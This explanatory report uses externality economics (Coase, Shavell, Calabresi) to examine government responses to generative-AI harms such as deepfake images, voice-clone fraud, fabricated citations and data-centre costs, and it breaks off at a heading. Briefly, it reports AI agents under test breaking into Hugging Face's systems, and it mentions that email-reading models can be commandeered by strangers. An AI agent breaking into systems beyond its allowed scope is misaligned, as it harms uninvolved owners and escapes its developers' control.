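# How governments respond to harms that generative AI products impose on others

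## What is a negative externality, and why does generative AI create them?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech, video or computer code on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of its effects, good and bad, fall on the people who choose to use it, but some fall on people who don't. Swindlers clone people's voices to defraud their relatives. People make sexual images of classmates or colleagues without their consent. Others are harmed by cyberattacks carried out with a model's help, by the unpaid use of their creative work in training, and by the higher electricity bills that data centres can bring to nearby households. Economists call such costs negative externalities, and governments have begun to respond to them with lawsuits, bans, labelling rules, taxes and the supervision of AI companies.

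Many of these products run on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks and that businesses can build into many products. The European Union's AI Act has a similar definition, which centers on "significant generality". The company that trains the model is the developer ("provider" in EU law). A deployer is a business or public body that builds the model into its own service or uses it in its work. The user is the person who gives the instructions, and a bystander is anyone else whom the product affects.

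The chain is often longer than that. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) also lists suppliers of data and computing power, hosting services, and firms that fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further for a narrower job. In a voice-cloning fraud, one company may have trained the speech model, another may sell the app, and a swindler uses it. If the swindler copies a grandchild's voice to get a grandfather to wire money, both the grandfather and the grandchild are bystanders.

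### Costs inside and outside the transaction

A negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 about examples such as factory smoke. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Pigou never used the word "externality".

A harm is a negative externality when it falls on someone who took no part in the deal. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, a 2023 law-and-economics article, Sarel imagines a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to compare American and European law on stolen goods, gets a wrong answer and copies it into a brief. The client's loss is an externality because the client never accepted OpenAI's terms. The lawyer's own embarrassment is not, because the lawyer accepted them and could have done without the product. OpenAI's terms in June 2023 also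 required users to cover the company against claims by third parties.

An internality is a cost that users impose on themselves and fail to take into account when choosing. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives the example of people who rely on a chatbot because it saves effort now, and overlook the harm it may do to their memory. The distinction matters for policy because better information might correct an internality, since users have every reason to act on it. Information does much less to correct an externality, because even a perfectly informed user can still leave the cost to somebody else.

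Some common complaints about AI do not fit neatly into this scheme. When a company replaces workers with software, the workers lose, but Faivre and Cen count only the spillovers as externalities, such as the payroll tax that the government no longer collects, and not the replacement itself. If data centres bid up the price of electricity, households lose roughly what power producers gain, and economists do not usually treat that as a market failure. But if a utility builds capacity for data centres, their demand falls short, and regulators let the utility spread the cost over all its customers, households pay for somebody else's decision.

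### Why refusing to buy does not help

Guerreiro and colleagues put both kinds of harm into one expression for a household's wellbeing. Without its time subscripts it reads:

v = y + (u − i² − p) × I − e²

Here y is income, u is what the product is worth to the household, and p is its price. The terms i² and e² are the internal and external harm that the household expects, in money. They are squared so that a deviation in either direction counts as a harm. I equals 1 if the household buys the product and 0 if it does not. When I is 0, the whole bracket is zero, including the internal harm. But the household still expects the external harm e², which is outside the bracket and grows in proportion to the number of other households that buy.

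Harms too small for anyone to notice can add up to more than a product is worth. Suppose a million households each value a product at $100 but expect it to do them $20 of harm, so each will pay up to $80. Suppose also that each user does a hundredth of a cent of harm to every household. If all million households buy the product, each suffers $100 of external harm for something worth $80 after the harm it expects to itself, even before paying for it. They would all be better off if nobody bought it, but a household that refuses on its own gives up the product and still suffers the $100 of harm.

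The developer has little reason to withhold the product. For each user in the model, it weighs $80 of revenue against at most its own loss, the same hundredth of a cent. A planner would weigh the $80 against everyone's losses, which total $100, and keep the product off the market.

If the households overlook the $20 of harm to themselves, that harm becomes an internality. They will pay $100 instead of $80, so the developer earns more from a product that is no better. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that internalities widen the gap between private and social interests more than externalities do, because the developer bears a little of the external harm but none of the internal harm. That ranking depends on the developer bearing some of the external harm, which seems doubtful for harms such as telephone fraud.

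### A safeguard that nobody buys

The same gap appears in a single company's decision about safety. For example, a voice-cloning service might have customers who are swindlers and together steal $30m a year from bystanders. A safeguard costing $5m a year, such as checking that people have agreed to have their voices copied, would cut the fraud to $10m a year.

| $m a year | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
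|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses to bystanders | 30 | 10 |
| Cost of the safeguard | 0 | 5 |
| Total cost to society | 30 | 15 |
| Cost to the company | 0 | 5 |

Society would gain $15m net from the safeguard. But the company bears none of the fraud losses, so it would spend $5m and get nothing back, and it does not buy the safeguard. Its honest customers will not ask for it either, because the check protects other people and makes the service slower to use. The company and these customers can make these choices without wishing anyone harm.

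Even the better outcome leaves $10m of fraud. If stopping that fraud would cost more than $10m, it is cheaper for society to tolerate it. Economists therefore say that the efficient level of harm is rarely zero.

### Why the victims do not pay for it themselves

An obvious objection is that the victims could pay the company to install the safeguard. It is worth $20m to them and costs $5m, so if they offered, say, $8m, both sides would be better off. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes this argument using a cattle-raiser and a farmer on neighbouring land with no fence between them, where a third steer would destroy $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs an extra $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and keeping it means giving up that money. The herd ends up the same size under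 either rule because keeping the steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 in both cases.

Economists later turned this argument into the Coase theorem. In Medema's (2020) version, rational people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient result whoever holds the legal rights at the start. The theorem concerns only efficiency, and who ends up richer still depends on the law. In the fraud example, the victims would be paying the company to stop helping people defraud them.

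Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. With voice cloning, they can't find each other, because nobody knows in advance whom the swindlers will call, so everyone is a possible victim. In a country of 100 million adults, the safeguard is worth 20 cents a year to each of them, which is too little to justify reading the company's offer. Each can also hope that the others will pay, since the safeguard would protect people who contributed nothing.

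Coase thought that even when bargaining fails, government is sometimes right to do nothing. Restraining one party always burdens that party, and a full assessment of a safeguard would count that burden. A consent check, for example, may inconvenience a film studio or a patient who can no longer speak. Officials also make mistakes and come under political pressure. But Coase thought regulation was most likely to help when many people are involved, as with smoke pollution, and AI-assisted fraud also involves many people.

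Governments have several ways to change the company's sums:

- Court liability lets victims sue the company for their losses.
- A tax charges the company for the harm that its sales do to others.
- Property rights give people control of their own voices, so that the company must get permission, and perhaps pay, before copying one.
- A ban forbids the service, or forbids copying a voice without consent.
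- Disclosure rules make the company mark its recordings as artificial.
- Prior supervision makes the company test the service, or satisfy a regulator, before release.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

Courts impose liability after harm occurs, and the fear of having to pay deters companies from causing it, whereas safety regulation sets in advance what companies must do. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed four tests for choosing between them, and Sarel has applied all four to ChatGPT.

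Whether a company or a regulator should decide how to handle a risk depends partly on who knows more about it. A company that understands its product better than officials do should make its own decisions and pay for the results, but if the regulator knows more, it should write the rule. Sarel thinks AI companies know more, because the technology moves too fast for officials to follow. Guerreiro and colleagues are less sure that anyone knows. They describe developers and regulators as honestly disagreeing about risks that neither has yet measured, so they prefer compulsory testing to a tax.

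Shavell also asks whether the injurer could pay for the harm. A company with few assets has little to fear from a lawsuit, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Sarel gives no general answer, because the defendant could be a rich company or a lone programmer.

Victims also often do not sue when the harm is spread thinly, when it comes to light only after the evidence has gone stale, or when nobody can tell who caused it. This lowers the damages a company expects to pay. In the voice-cloning example, if the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the fraud, it faces $6m in damages without the safeguard. With the safeguard, it would pay $2m in damages plus $5m for the safeguard, or $7m, so it still does not buy it. The safeguard becomes worthwhile to the company only when it expects to bear more than a quarter of the losses.

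The last test is administrative cost. A regulator must deal with every company, careful or not, while courts hear only the cases where something went wrong. Sarel adds that an AI company can move its servers to another country if it dislikes the rules.

Sarel counts three tests that lean towards liability for ChatGPT, though the one about ability to pay does so only if the company has the money. The test about lawsuits favours regulation unless the law makes suing easier. But counting may be the wrong way to use the tests. If victims never sue, nothing obliges the company to use what it knows about its product, however well it understands it.

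Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone, since regulators know too little about risk and the threat of a lawsuit is usually too weak. Sarel is more cautious, because if obeying the rules protects a company from lawsuits, a company that could cheaply do more to prevent harm will do only what the rules require.

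### What is different about generative AI

This theory is not specific to AI. Many existing AI rules were written for an earlier kind of system, which Wang and Barocas call predictive AI. A predictive model is built for one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. Its developer and deployer usually know what it is for, and often build it together. Examiners can test it on past cases with known outcomes. Generative models disrupt these arrangements in several ways.

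The same generative AI model may write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, and each use raises its own concerns and has its own body of law. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Rules that apply to all of them therefore tend to focus on those features, and Wang and Barocas call the result "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

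General models are also harder to test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and Barocas object that the answer depends on what people later do with the model. This objection is strongest against attempts to foresee every harm, and much weaker against narrow questions that an inspector could quickly answer, such as whether a voice-cloning service will copy a voice without proof of consent.

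Other firms then adapt the models. Roughly speaking, American product law holds a parts supplier liable for an injury if the part itself was defective or if the supplier was substantially involved in fitting it into the final product. That rule works for a brake pad, which doesn't change when it is installed in a car. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and afterwards nobody can cleanly separate the developer's work from the adapter's. Wang and Barocas expect expensive litigation over who caused a given harm.

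Finally, the developer often does not know the person who does the damage. Courts are reluctant to hold a company responsible for harm it could not have foreseen, and they do not blame telephone makers for crimes that people plan by telephone. The comparison fits the developer of a general-purpose model better than the voice-cloning company, which can guess fairly well how some of its customers misuse its product. Wang and Barocas do not want developers excused, either. A handful of companies train the models that everyone else depends on, and those companies still control what they release.

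They advise regulating uses and consequences, and reserving technical thresholds for severe and plausible dangers that other rules cannot reach, such as help with biological weapons. They cite European law on genetically modified crops as a warning. It covered one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which alter crops at random and may be no safer. They also want regulators to examine every step that leads to a harm, including those that don't involve AI. In the voice-cloning case, one such step is the bank transfer. Holding large payments to new recipients for a day might stop more fraud, at less cost, than any change to the model.

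## Which harms have regulators been asked to address?

Charities, artists, consumer groups, state attorneys general and legislators have all asked governments to act on generative AI, but over very different harms. A fake nude picture of a schoolgirl is clearly an externality, while a chatbot user's growing dependence on the product is closer to an internality. Economists might not call a translator's loss of work to software a market failure at all.

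The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for governments, found many documented cases of fraud, blackmail and sexual images made with AI, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Most of the available figures count reports or incidents. These counts rise when harm increases or when more people look for it, and they miss victims too embarrassed to come forward.

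### Sexual images and child abuse material

The victims are the people in the images, mostly women and girls, who were not party to any deal with the company. The best estimate of their number comes from a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, in which 2.2% of respondents, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. A broad survey can count cases that were never reported as crimes. But it misses people who don't know the images exist, and some respondents may blame AI for a picture that somebody edited by hand.

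Counts of child sexual exploitation reports linked to generative AI need careful interpretation. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where American technology companies and the public report suspected child sexual exploitation. It received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and these "contained no actionable information", according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*. A researcher at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, recounted that Amazon had scanned its models' training data and reported every match with known images of real victims. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

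That leaves more than 400,000 reports for 2025, which NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page divides as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse material in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users putting an abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
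| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to know what | 200,000+ |

Even the smaller total is therefore a poor measure of how much new material people are making. About half the reports contain no explanation of what the AI did. The files themselves may be a better guide. NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the reporting companies had labelled only about 11,000. NCMEC also counts more than 275 direct victims identified in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

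The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them taken down, uses a stricter measure, because its analysts assess each file. Its *AI CSAM Report 2026* counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, still a small share of all the material the IWF handles. Growth has since sped up. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

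Children are also reporting faked sexual images of themselves more often. British children sent 420 such reports to a removal service in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than generative AI.

The IWF has asked EU lawmakers to outlaw all forms of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (*Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026). It also wants them to ban "nudification" apps, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, and to require companies to design AI products safely from the start. These demands gained force in January 2026, when users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok undress pictures of real people. Labeling images as AI-generated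 would not meet these demands, because an abuse image does harm even when everyone knows it is fake.

### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud with cloned voices and faces is also an externality. It harms the person who sends the money, the person whose voice the fraudster copies and sometimes a bank or an employer. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative. In one experiment they cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

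That experiment shows what the technology can do, but it doesn't measure how much money people lose to it. The count of incidents kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has risen sharply since 2021, but it includes deepfake pornography and other generated content as well as fraud. A good estimate would also have to subtract the fraud that the same criminals would have committed with ordinary phone calls, and nobody seems to have done this. The earlier example assumed that the regulator knew the voice-cloning service's annual fraud was $30m, but regulators don't have such a figure in any real case.

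In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025, which would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI. The penalties would apply to the person who commits the fraud and would not change AI developers' incentives.

### False information

False answers often hurt someone other than the user who relies on them. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and make it delete the statement and correct its model. Holmen had typed in the question himself, but he feared that others would read such an answer and believe it.

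Fabricated citations in court are easier to count because judges write about them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It passed 500 cases in November 2025. The database covers only what a judge or an opponent noticed, so it can't show how often lawyers file invented cases. The client's weakened case, the opponent's wasted fees and the judge's time are externalities, while the lawyer's own fine may be an internality.

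Invented references in scientific journals impose a similar burden on editors and readers. Faivre and Cen argue that false content takes much less work to produce than to check, so the burden shifts from those who generate it to those who must verify it. They concede that this burden is spread across many people and hard to value in money. The evidence on deliberate persuasion is better, though it comes mostly from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that its use for manipulation outside experiments is not yet widespread.

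### Self-harm and dependence among users

Here the person harmed is usually the customer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. The estimate measures distress among users, not harm caused by the product. Some of these users would have been just as distressed without a chatbot, and the conversation may have helped some of them.

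There is less evidence about dependence. Companion apps, which offer conversation with an invented friend or partner, have tens of millions of users. Bengio and colleagues found that a small share of these users show patterns of greater loneliness and less contact with other people. These patterns don't establish whether the apps make people lonely or lonely people choose the apps.

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and allied groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and the state attorneys general to investigate chatbots that posed as licensed therapists. Families have sued over suicides, and in October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT.

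The term "internality" only partly fits these harms. An internality is a cost to oneself that a person could weigh but fails to, as when an adult uses a chatbot too much. The term fits badly for a child or someone in a psychiatric crisis, and a suicide also does terrible harm to a family that never agreed to the risk.

### Cyberattacks, weapons and break-ins by AI agents

Cyberattacks harm the businesses, hospitals and public bodies that attackers break into, and the people who depend on them. Criminal groups and attackers associated with governments already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to Bengio and colleagues. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human oversight, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software before anyone attacks it, and it remains uncertain whether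 attackers or defenders will gain more. Cyberattacks are clearly an externality, but it is unknown how much AI adds to the harm they cause.

With biological and chemical weapons, it would be reckless to wait for a record of harm before acting. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The safeguards show what the companies feared, but they don't establish how much a model would help a would-be attacker, who also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

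AI agents can also break into computer systems without any human wanting them to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and in November California sued OpenAI over the attack. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so its losses were an externality, even though no user had misused the agents. Investigators can reconstruct individual incidents like this one in detail, but they can't reliably estimate how often they happen.

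Requests about these dangers have mostly gone to legislators. In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies gave grim public warnings. The two party leaders in the House of Representatives disagreed about how to respond, as NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) recounts. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, called on the leading companies to regulate themselves and opposed a moratorium, saying America would lose its lead over China. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for "decisive congressional action immediately".

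### Unpaid use of creative work

Writers, artists and musicians complain that developers train models on their work without permission or payment, and that the models then compete with them. In the United States they have mostly gone to court. Artists sued the image company Stability AI, and authors sued Anthropic. The court in the Anthropic case held that training on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. In Britain, more than 400 musicians, writers and other artists asked the prime minister in May 2025 to back a rule requiring developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used.

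The amount of text copied is easier to estimate than the income authors lost. Faivre and Cen put the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 240 billion unique tokens (words or parts of words), equivalent to a few million books. Meta trained its later Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The lost income is uncertain because some authors would never have sold a licence, and some buyers of AI text would never have hired a writer.

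Whether this is an externality depends on the complaint. Faivre and Cen think it is one even if training is lawful, because developers profit from work they neither credit nor pay for. A sceptic could reply that human novelists also learn from other people's books and then compete with them, and nobody calls that a market failure. This reply is weaker when a model reproduces passages or pictures from its training data, as researchers have shown some models can. It is also weaker if unpaid use reduces the reward for new work so much that people produce less of it, because readers then lose too.

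### Electricity and water near data centres

Residents near data centres complain of higher electricity bills. In Ohio's data centre corridor, the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of rising demand from data centres. Utilities pass on the cost of fuel, repairs and new lines too. Faivre and Cen also mention reports that electricity prices rose 267% in five years, but that was the highest rise in wholesale prices near data centres, and household bills rose by far less.

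Bengio and colleagues cite a median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of America's electricity by the end of 2030. Demand on that scale will raise prices for everyone on a strained grid, but the clearer externality is still the cost of unused capacity that utilities pass on to households.

Water is a somewhat stronger case. Utilities usually price it to cover pipes and treatment, and keep the price low so everyone can afford it. A data centre that cools its machines with drinking water pays the same low price, even where water is scarce. Its neighbours may then face low pressure or interruptions. Faivre and Cen add that the burden often falls on rural and poorer residents, which is a reason to compensate them but isn't what makes the burden an externality.

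Politicians have paid unusual attention to data centres' effect on electricity bills. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with data centres' energy use in mind. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on data centres' electricity, and Ohio's regulators imposed a special tariff on them. In September 2026 the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Perhaps this harm gets more attention than forecast ones, such as biological weapons, because voters see it on their monthly bills.

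### Job loss

Suppose a firm pays a translator $60,000 a year and finds software that does the same work for $10,000. The translator moves to another job at $45,000. The firm gains $50,000, the translator loses $15,000, and society is $35,000 better off. The translator's loss is real, but it came only through a lower price for translation. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and they do not usually treat it as a market failure, because the same thing happens whenever a better or cheaper competitor arrives. A government may still want to help the translator for reasons of fairness.

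The layoff can have true externalities too. If payroll taxes take 15% of wages, the government loses $2,250 a year on the translator's lower salary, which the firm did not take into account. The government recovers some of this through tax on the firm's higher profit. If the translator finds no other work, the lost salary of $60,000 is larger than the firm's saving, and the government may also have to pay unemployment benefits.

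Faivre and Cen also describe a theory by Falk and Tsoukalas, in which laid-off workers spend less and so reduce every firm's sales. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but suffers only a small part of the lost sales, so firms together automate too much. This would be a true externality, but it would arise only if many workers lost income for a long time. The early evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed shows no effect on overall employment, though it shows some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

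Requests for action here are mostly about sharing the gains from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of stock to a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, with contributions from technology firms, to support workers and pay for infrastructure and environmental repairs.

### How experts and the public rank the risks

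Counts of past harm are incomplete and cannot cover disasters that have not happened, so some researchers survey experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, a series of anonymous surveys in which participants see each other's answers and can change their own. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They saw the group's ratings and reasons in October and November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

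The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, and the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In the other scenario, governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and five risks stayed above 10%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical measures |
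|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | at least 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | at least 10% | 11% |

These percentages are opinions, not frequencies. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, all of whom claimed expertise in the relevant field, and people who study a danger may overestimate it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that in earlier research, specialists gave extreme events higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. They also warn against concluding that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because they did not assess the chance of at least one occurring and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

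The meaning of "catastrophic" matters even more, because the term covered more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100bn, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10m, which would make a million deaths over a hundred times worse than the financial threshold. A 12% chance of catastrophe might therefore mean mass death to one expert and a very expensive software failure to another. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10bn, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

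The ratings are more useful for comparing risks than for predicting disasters. They suggest that the best-documented harms, such as sexual images, are not the ones experts consider most dangerous. The rankings also depend on the question asked. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name three top concerns, but only twentieth for severity. The experts held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks.

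Members of the public also tell pollsters that they want government to act. In a Savanta poll that accompanied the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82% of British adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. The Gallup result is more informative because respondents had to weigh rules against slower development, though they did not have to choose among harms.

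| Harm | Who bears it | Who asked for what | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of adults | The people shown, mostly women | Campaigners want bans on nudification apps | Fair: a ten-country survey, but self-reported |
| Child abuse material | Children | IWF asked EU lawmakers to criminalise all of it | Good that it is growing; poor on the total |
| Fraud and impersonation | People deceived or imitated, banks | Two US representatives proposed higher penalties | Many cases, no reliable total |
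| False information | Clients, courts, readers, people defamed | noyb asked Norway's data protection authority for a correction and a fine | Good count of court cases that judges noticed; weak elsewhere |
| Self-harm and dependence | Users and their families | Consumer groups asked the FTC and states to investigate | Estimates of distress, little on cause |
| Cyberattacks | Businesses, public bodies, their customers | Jeffries called for immediate action by Congress | Good on capability, poor on added losses |
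| Biological and chemical weapons | Potentially anyone | Jeffries called for immediate action by Congress | Tests and expert opinion |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Owners of the systems entered | California sued OpenAI | Good on single incidents, no rate |
| Unpaid creative work | Writers, artists, musicians | British artists asked for disclosure; Americans sued | Good on scale of use, poor on lost income |
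| Electricity and water costs | Households near data centres | Warren called for a tax | Bills are measurable; AI's share is uncertain |
| Job loss | Workers, public budgets | Sanders and Kelly proposed public funds | No overall effect so far, some signs among young workers |

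## Who is best placed to prevent a harm?

Most of these harms involve several parties, each of whom could have prevented the harm, so lawmakers must decide which of them to make responsible for preventing it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the burden on the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, which economists call the least-cost avoider. He wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

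The rule applies regardless of who is most to blame. A swindler is more to blame for a fraud than the bank that processed the payment. But swindlers commit fraud even though it is illegal, and the police often can't find them, so the bank may still be able to stop the money at the lowest cost.

When the parties can't bargain as Coase described, as with telephone fraud, the burden tends to stay where the law first put it, so putting it on the wrong party is expensive. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of a harm with the cost of avoiding it, and then to act on the answer. That party must therefore know about the danger and have some control over it.

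### What each party knows and controls

In AI supply chains, the firm that knows about a risk is often not the one that can control it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their model's limits and how it tends to fail, but not what customers will do with it. Some deployers adapt a model for a particular trade and bring it into the settings where harm happens, though they are often smaller and less skilled than the developer. Other deployers, such as banks, use the finished product in their own work. They know how a mistake would harm their customers, but they may never hear about a weakness the developer found.

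Suppliers keep some of this information secret for commercial reasons and don't have some of it. A risk may also appear only when one firm's software is combined with another's. For example, a model that follows instructions well and a program that reads incoming email are each useful, but combining them may let a stranger give the model orders by sending an email.

AI agents widen the gap because the user sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it, sometimes by using other agents. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm that uses the agent primarily responsible, but also give its suppliers duties based on what each knows and can prevent. Microsoft, which sells AI models, funded their work, though advice to regulate suppliers does not obviously serve its interests.

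Harm also passes through companies that have no part in making or selling the AI product:

| Party | What it knows | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model can do and how it fails | Filter training data, block requests, withhold the model | Does not know most of the uses |
| Deployer | The purpose and the customers | Check identity or consent, limit features | Often lacks skill and information |
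| Social media platform | What is spreading, and from which accounts | Remove material, suspend accounts | Usually acts after the material exists |
| Phone network | Where calls come from, and how many | Block calls from faked numbers | Does not know what callers say |
| Bank | A customer's usual payments | Delay, question or refuse a payment | Can stop only harms that involve a payment |
| Person targeted | Their own family and affairs | Ring back to check | Has no warning and may panic |

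The least-cost avoider therefore changes from harm to harm. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, and nobody else could prevent the invention of a case with so little effort. A fake nude of a schoolgirl involves no payment to delay, and a platform may remove the picture only after her classmates have seen it, so the maker of the nudification app seems better placed to prevent the harm. When an agent breaks out of a test, the developer is the obvious candidate because it chose the test and set up the computers.

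### A worked example

Suppose voice-clone fraud costs its victims $20m a year. The developer of the speech model could check that people have agreed to have their voices copied, which would cost $2m a year and prevent $12m of fraud. Banks could instead hold large payments to new recipients for a day. That would also prevent $12m of fraud but cost $5m, partly because honest customers would have to wait.

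| $m a year | Fraud that remains | Cost of prevention | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Developer's consent check | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Banks' payment delay | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Consent check, if swindlers can switch models | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Payment delay, if swindlers can switch models | 8 | 5 | 13 |

If swindlers have no other model to use, the developer is the least-cost avoider, because it gets the same result for $3m less. Adding the delay as well would cost slightly more than it saves. It would cost $5m and, if it stops 60% of the remaining $8m of fraud, avert $4.8m.

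Banks become better placed to prevent the fraud if swindlers can switch to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because its developer no longer controls how people use it. The consent check then averts only $1m of fraud and costs more than it saves. The payment delay works as well as before, since it doesn't depend on which software produced the voice.

The party best placed to prevent the fraud can change well before every swindler switches to another model. The developer's check is better than the banks' delay only while it averts more than $9m, so the banks become better placed once a quarter of the fraud that the check would have stopped has moved to another model. A regulator would have to estimate that share, because swindlers don't report which software they use.

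Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. The rule gives banks a reason to find the cheapest precaution instead of waiting for a regulator to choose one.

### How far open-weight models limit developers' duties

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think open-weight models seriously weaken any policy that relies on developers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that these models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and the main techniques for building it are widely known. To keep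 a dangerous ability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and access to many commercial ones, and honest users would lose them too.

Even a gap of several years might not help much against fraud, because a voice that can convince a frightened grandfather on the phone doesn't require the best model.

But switching models takes some effort, and some offenders won't bother. An organised fraud ring will probably download another model. A schoolboy who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may try the first app he finds and give up if it refuses. Safeguards on commercial products may therefore stop more casual offenders than professional ones, and casual offenders matter a great deal in the case of sexual images.

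A few months can also be valuable if defenders use them. When a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can give software makers early access so they can repair the flaws before attackers have anything similar. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders this time, but they don't want governments to rely on it.

The developer of an open-weight model decides what goes into the training data and whether to release the model. It can't recall the model afterwards, so any duty to prevent misuse has to apply before release.

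### Whom experts hold responsible

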